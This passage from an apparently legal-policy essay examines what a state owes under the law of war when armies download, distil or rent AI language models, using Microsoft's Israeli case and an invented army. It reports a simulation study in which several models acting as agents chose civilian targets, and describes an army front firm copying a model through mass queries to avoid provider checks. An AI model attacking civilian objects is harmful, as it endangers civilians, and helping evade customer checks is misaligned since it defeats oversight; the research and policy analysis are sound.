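Now suppose the company publishes the weights in January. In March the army downloads them, and neither the company nor any government learns of it. In June the home state may find out from the UN report, if the investigators identified the model. It can then complain to the army's government, publish a warning about the model's known errors and stop the company from providing paid support, but it cannot take the model away. Nearly everything due diligence could require would therefore have to be done before the release, when the state knows least.

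A sensible assessment in January would compare the model with those that armies can already download and test it in the languages of current wars. Officials would have found a specific risk if it translates the border province's dialect much better than anything else available, but very little if it is slightly better at everything. Such a study might take a large company a few weeks but could seriously burden a start-up with six employees, which is a reason to limit the requirement to the most capable models or have the government do the testing.

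The state could also require the company to offer only hosted access for the first six months. The army's account would then appear in March and the UN report in June, before the company released the weights. The government could decide whether to allow the release with some knowledge of who wanted the weights and why. An army could get around this by waiting, or by using another country's model in the meantime. During the delay, people who cannot send their data to somebody else's server would also be unable to use the model.

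I doubt a court would find it unreasonable to permit the release, because in January there was no known recipient and no unlawful attack. A home state that required no assessment of a very capable model would be in a weaker position, at least if it already knew that armies were adapting such models, as the United States has known since the reports on ChatBIT. Even then, a claimant would have to show that an assessment might have made a difference.

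### Testing a model against the law of war

A pre-release assessment needs tests, and few of those in use concern IHL. Shoker and Dorsey write in *Testing the Limits* that the leading companies set most of their own safety standards, and that the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover international law or support for military decisions. Shoker formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, so she knows at least one company's practice first-hand. She and Dorsey criticise laws such as Illinois's SB 315 for following the companies' priorities, which emphasise cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They report that American forces have meanwhile used language models to identify and prioritise targets in Iran.

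Researchers have begun to build their own tests. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 act as agents in 90 multi-turn crisis simulations, each set in one of three regions. He measured how often the models chose civilian or dual-use targets and how many simulated civilian casualties their choices implied. All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The average simulated casualty score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

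The differences between models are the most useful result for a home state. If one model attacks civilian objects nearly four times as often as another in the same simulations, an official has something concrete to raise with the developer of the worse one. But the models tested were older and unmodified, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how a version adapted for an army would behave. The simulations also had the models choose targets, which none of the documented foreign users is known to have had them do, so the results don't show how often a model would make other errors, such as mistaking a caller's cousin for a commander.

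For the invented army, the right test would use recordings in the local dialect and count the errors that change who someone is or where they live. If one summary in 500 contained such an error, an army that processes 100,000 calls a month would get 200 dangerously wrong summaries. How many of these led to a strike would depend on the linguists, who are not included in any test of the model.

Shoker and Dorsey make the same point more generally. They want testers to examine the whole arrangement, including the data, the interface, the operators, the chain of command and how quickly officers must decide. They would also reverse the burden of proof, so that a state must show before deployment that it can use the system lawfully. Only the user state can run such a test. A home state could still make the test a condition of hosted access and ask the army for the results before the targeting unit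 gets an account, but it can't do this with a downloaded model. I don't think a test could support a general certificate that a model "complies with IHL", because one headquarters may use a summary as part of a careful decision while another carelessly relies on the same summary alone.

### The same model at second hand

In the distillation version, the army never uses the company's model. In January a software firm with no visible military links opens an account and sends 400,000 requests in three weeks. The firm uses the resulting translations and summaries to train a smaller model, which the army installs on its own machines in March.

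The only good opportunity to intervene is during those three weeks. The provider can see the volume of requests, and perhaps that they cover the dialect more systematically than an ordinary customer's would. It can ask who owns the firm, slow down the account or close it. The home state could require such checks and have providers share warnings, so that a customer rejected by one company does not simply go to another. The checks would also affect lawful customers who need many answers quickly, such as translation agencies and universities. Some would have to explain their business to the provider, and a few would lose access by mistake.

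After March the home state can find little. UN investigators who examined the army's system would see a model with another name, built by another company. The smaller model may also make mistakes that the original does not. If its training examples included few words for kinship, for instance, it might get them wrong, and the home state's January test of the original would not reveal those errors.

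A government might be acting unreasonably if it required no customer checks after repeated reports that military researchers were copying its companies' models. The United States has had such reports since at least the Reuters review of Chinese research. But the reports concern the loss of a capability, and a claimant would need to connect the missing checks to unlawful attacks. In the invented case, the government would have had to foresee in January that a software firm was working for an army and that the army's officers would stop listening to recordings some weeks later, and hardly any court would expect that.

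### The army will find another supplier

The Israeli case gives this objection some support. The unit that lost its Microsoft storage had apparently planned to move to Amazon. The Decoder, citing Globes, reports that Israeli defence units have since shifted large parts of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google, and that the ministry wants a smaller contract with Microsoft from the end of 2026.

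The example is weaker, however, as an argument against a *state's* duty, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google are all American. One company's refusal sends the customer to its competitors, but the home state could apply the same restriction to all three. The objection is stronger against a host state's duty. Under Israel's Nimbus programme, Amazon and Google agreed to build data centres in Israel to keep government and security data beyond the reach of foreign regulators. If the recordings are now in one of those centres, the Netherlands and Ireland cannot affect them by acting against data centres on their own territory.

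Substitution also takes time, and the replacement may be worse. If the invented army had to install a downloaded model in July, it might finish by September, in which case the family would still die, or it might need until November. Nobody can know in June how quickly the army will adapt, so it makes sense that the ICJ refused to accept futility as a defence in the Bosnian genocide case. The futility objection is stronger against burdensome measures than against easy ones. Closing one account is worthwhile even if it may only cause a delay, but holding back a whole release for months is much harder to defend when an equally good foreign model is already free.

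### Whether a state may look inside private use

Microsoft's review shows that a home state can learn about a foreign military's use of a provider's services without mass inspection of private data. The company refused to open the ministry's files, but account and billing records, internal messages and a newspaper's specific allegations were enough to justify the September decision, and nobody had to listen to a call. A state could require providers to keep the same kind of information about military customers and disclose it on request, while leaving everyone else's accounts alone.

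Microsoft describes privacy as a fundamental right, which fits an individual's email better than an intelligence unit's archive. An army has an interest in secrecy that other governments often respect for good reasons, but that interest is not a human right. The people whose calls the unit recorded have the strongest claim to privacy in the Azure archive. Their claim is also a reason for investigators to avoid reading the files if they can, because a search would expose the conversations a second time.

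Restraint is also practical. If foreign ministries believed Washington could read whatever they stored with American companies, many would leave, and the United States would lose both their business and the ability to suspend their service. They would accept a narrow rule on records more easily than a power to inspect content.

The objection succeeds completely once the model runs on the army's own machines. Microsoft cannot see what happens there, and its home state could do so only through espionage. Due diligence still requires the state to take seriously what others find, though it does not require the impossible. In the Microsoft case the crucial information came from journalists and their sources, and in the invented case it comes from a deserter. A state would learn more, at very little cost, if it protected whistleblowers at AI companies and assigned an official to read investigators'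 reports.

### Lawful users of open models

Hospitals, universities and small companies run downloaded models because they can keep their data on their own machines and adapt the model without asking permission. Aid agencies that translate for refugees and human rights groups that sort evidence of air strikes can do the same. A ban on publishing weights would affect all of these users, while suspending an account affects one customer. The army that the ban is meant to stop might still obtain a similar model elsewhere.

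The strongest objection to restricting a model, at least one like Llama or Qwen, is that the benefits of release are certain and widespread, while the contribution to an unlawful attack is uncertain and would come from very few users. A standard of reasonable care has to count both. Publication also lets outside researchers find faults. Drinkall could test Llama 3.1 without a military's permission, and someone else could test how well it understands a dialect.

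Whether a ban on release would do more harm than good depends on the model. If a company fine-tuned Llama on an army's past targeting decisions and proposed to publish the result, a ban would harm few civilian users such as hospitals. An assessment that ends in permission to publish would delay lawful users by a few weeks at most. The objection that restrictions harm lawful users therefore applies to bans, and governments stretch it too far when they cite it against any inquiry at all.

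### Company policies as a substitute

In the Israeli case, the measures that reached a military user came from a company applying its own rules. A home state might therefore argue that it can leave the matter to company policy.

According to its May 2025 statement, Microsoft requires customers to maintain human oversight of AI and forbids them to use its cloud and AI services in any way that "inflicts harm on individuals or organizations". Read literally, the ban is much stricter than IHL, because even a lawful attack on a combatant inflicts harm. Microsoft evidently does not read it that way, since it sells AI services to a defence ministry at war. When it did act, it relied on the narrower principle that it does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians.

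Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance and a duty to prevent unlawful attacks cover different things. Recording a whole population's calls need not lead to an attack, and an army can bomb the wrong house after intercepting a single call. Microsoft could enforce its ban perfectly and still serve the hypothetical army, which might have tapped only the phones of suspected rebels. The requirement of human oversight would be more useful, since the army's officers had stopped checking the summaries. But Microsoft would have to find out that they had stopped, and decide that a hurried officer's approval of a strike does not count as oversight.

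Policies also differ between companies and change over time. Smith told his employees that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and, like any company, decides what to offer its customers. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* contrasts Microsoft's response with that of Palantir, an American data analysis company that is proud of its ties with the Israeli military. Drinkall notes that Google, like OpenAI, has removed an earlier prohibition on military use from its policies. Shoker and Dorsey think that even the "red lines" companies still advertise set a very low bar, because they concern weapons that operate without any human involvement and leave out the tools that now help officers choose targets.

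The measures Microsoft promised in June 2026 include stronger reviews before it signs national security contracts, periodic reviews of its policies as circumstances change, and a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. A careful government would ask for similar measures, but these are voluntary, and Microsoft will report on its own progress. In December 2025, shareholders rejected a proposal for the company to assess how well its human rights checks work, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance* (2026).

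A state could make such policies enforceable. It could require every provider with military customers to have one, use IHL as the standard, keep the relevant records and report serious breaches to an authority that can order a suspension. In the invented case, the home state would have little left to do about the unit's account if the company closed it in July on its own initiative. But if the company decided that its policy allowed the service to continue, the state would still have to make its own decision before September.
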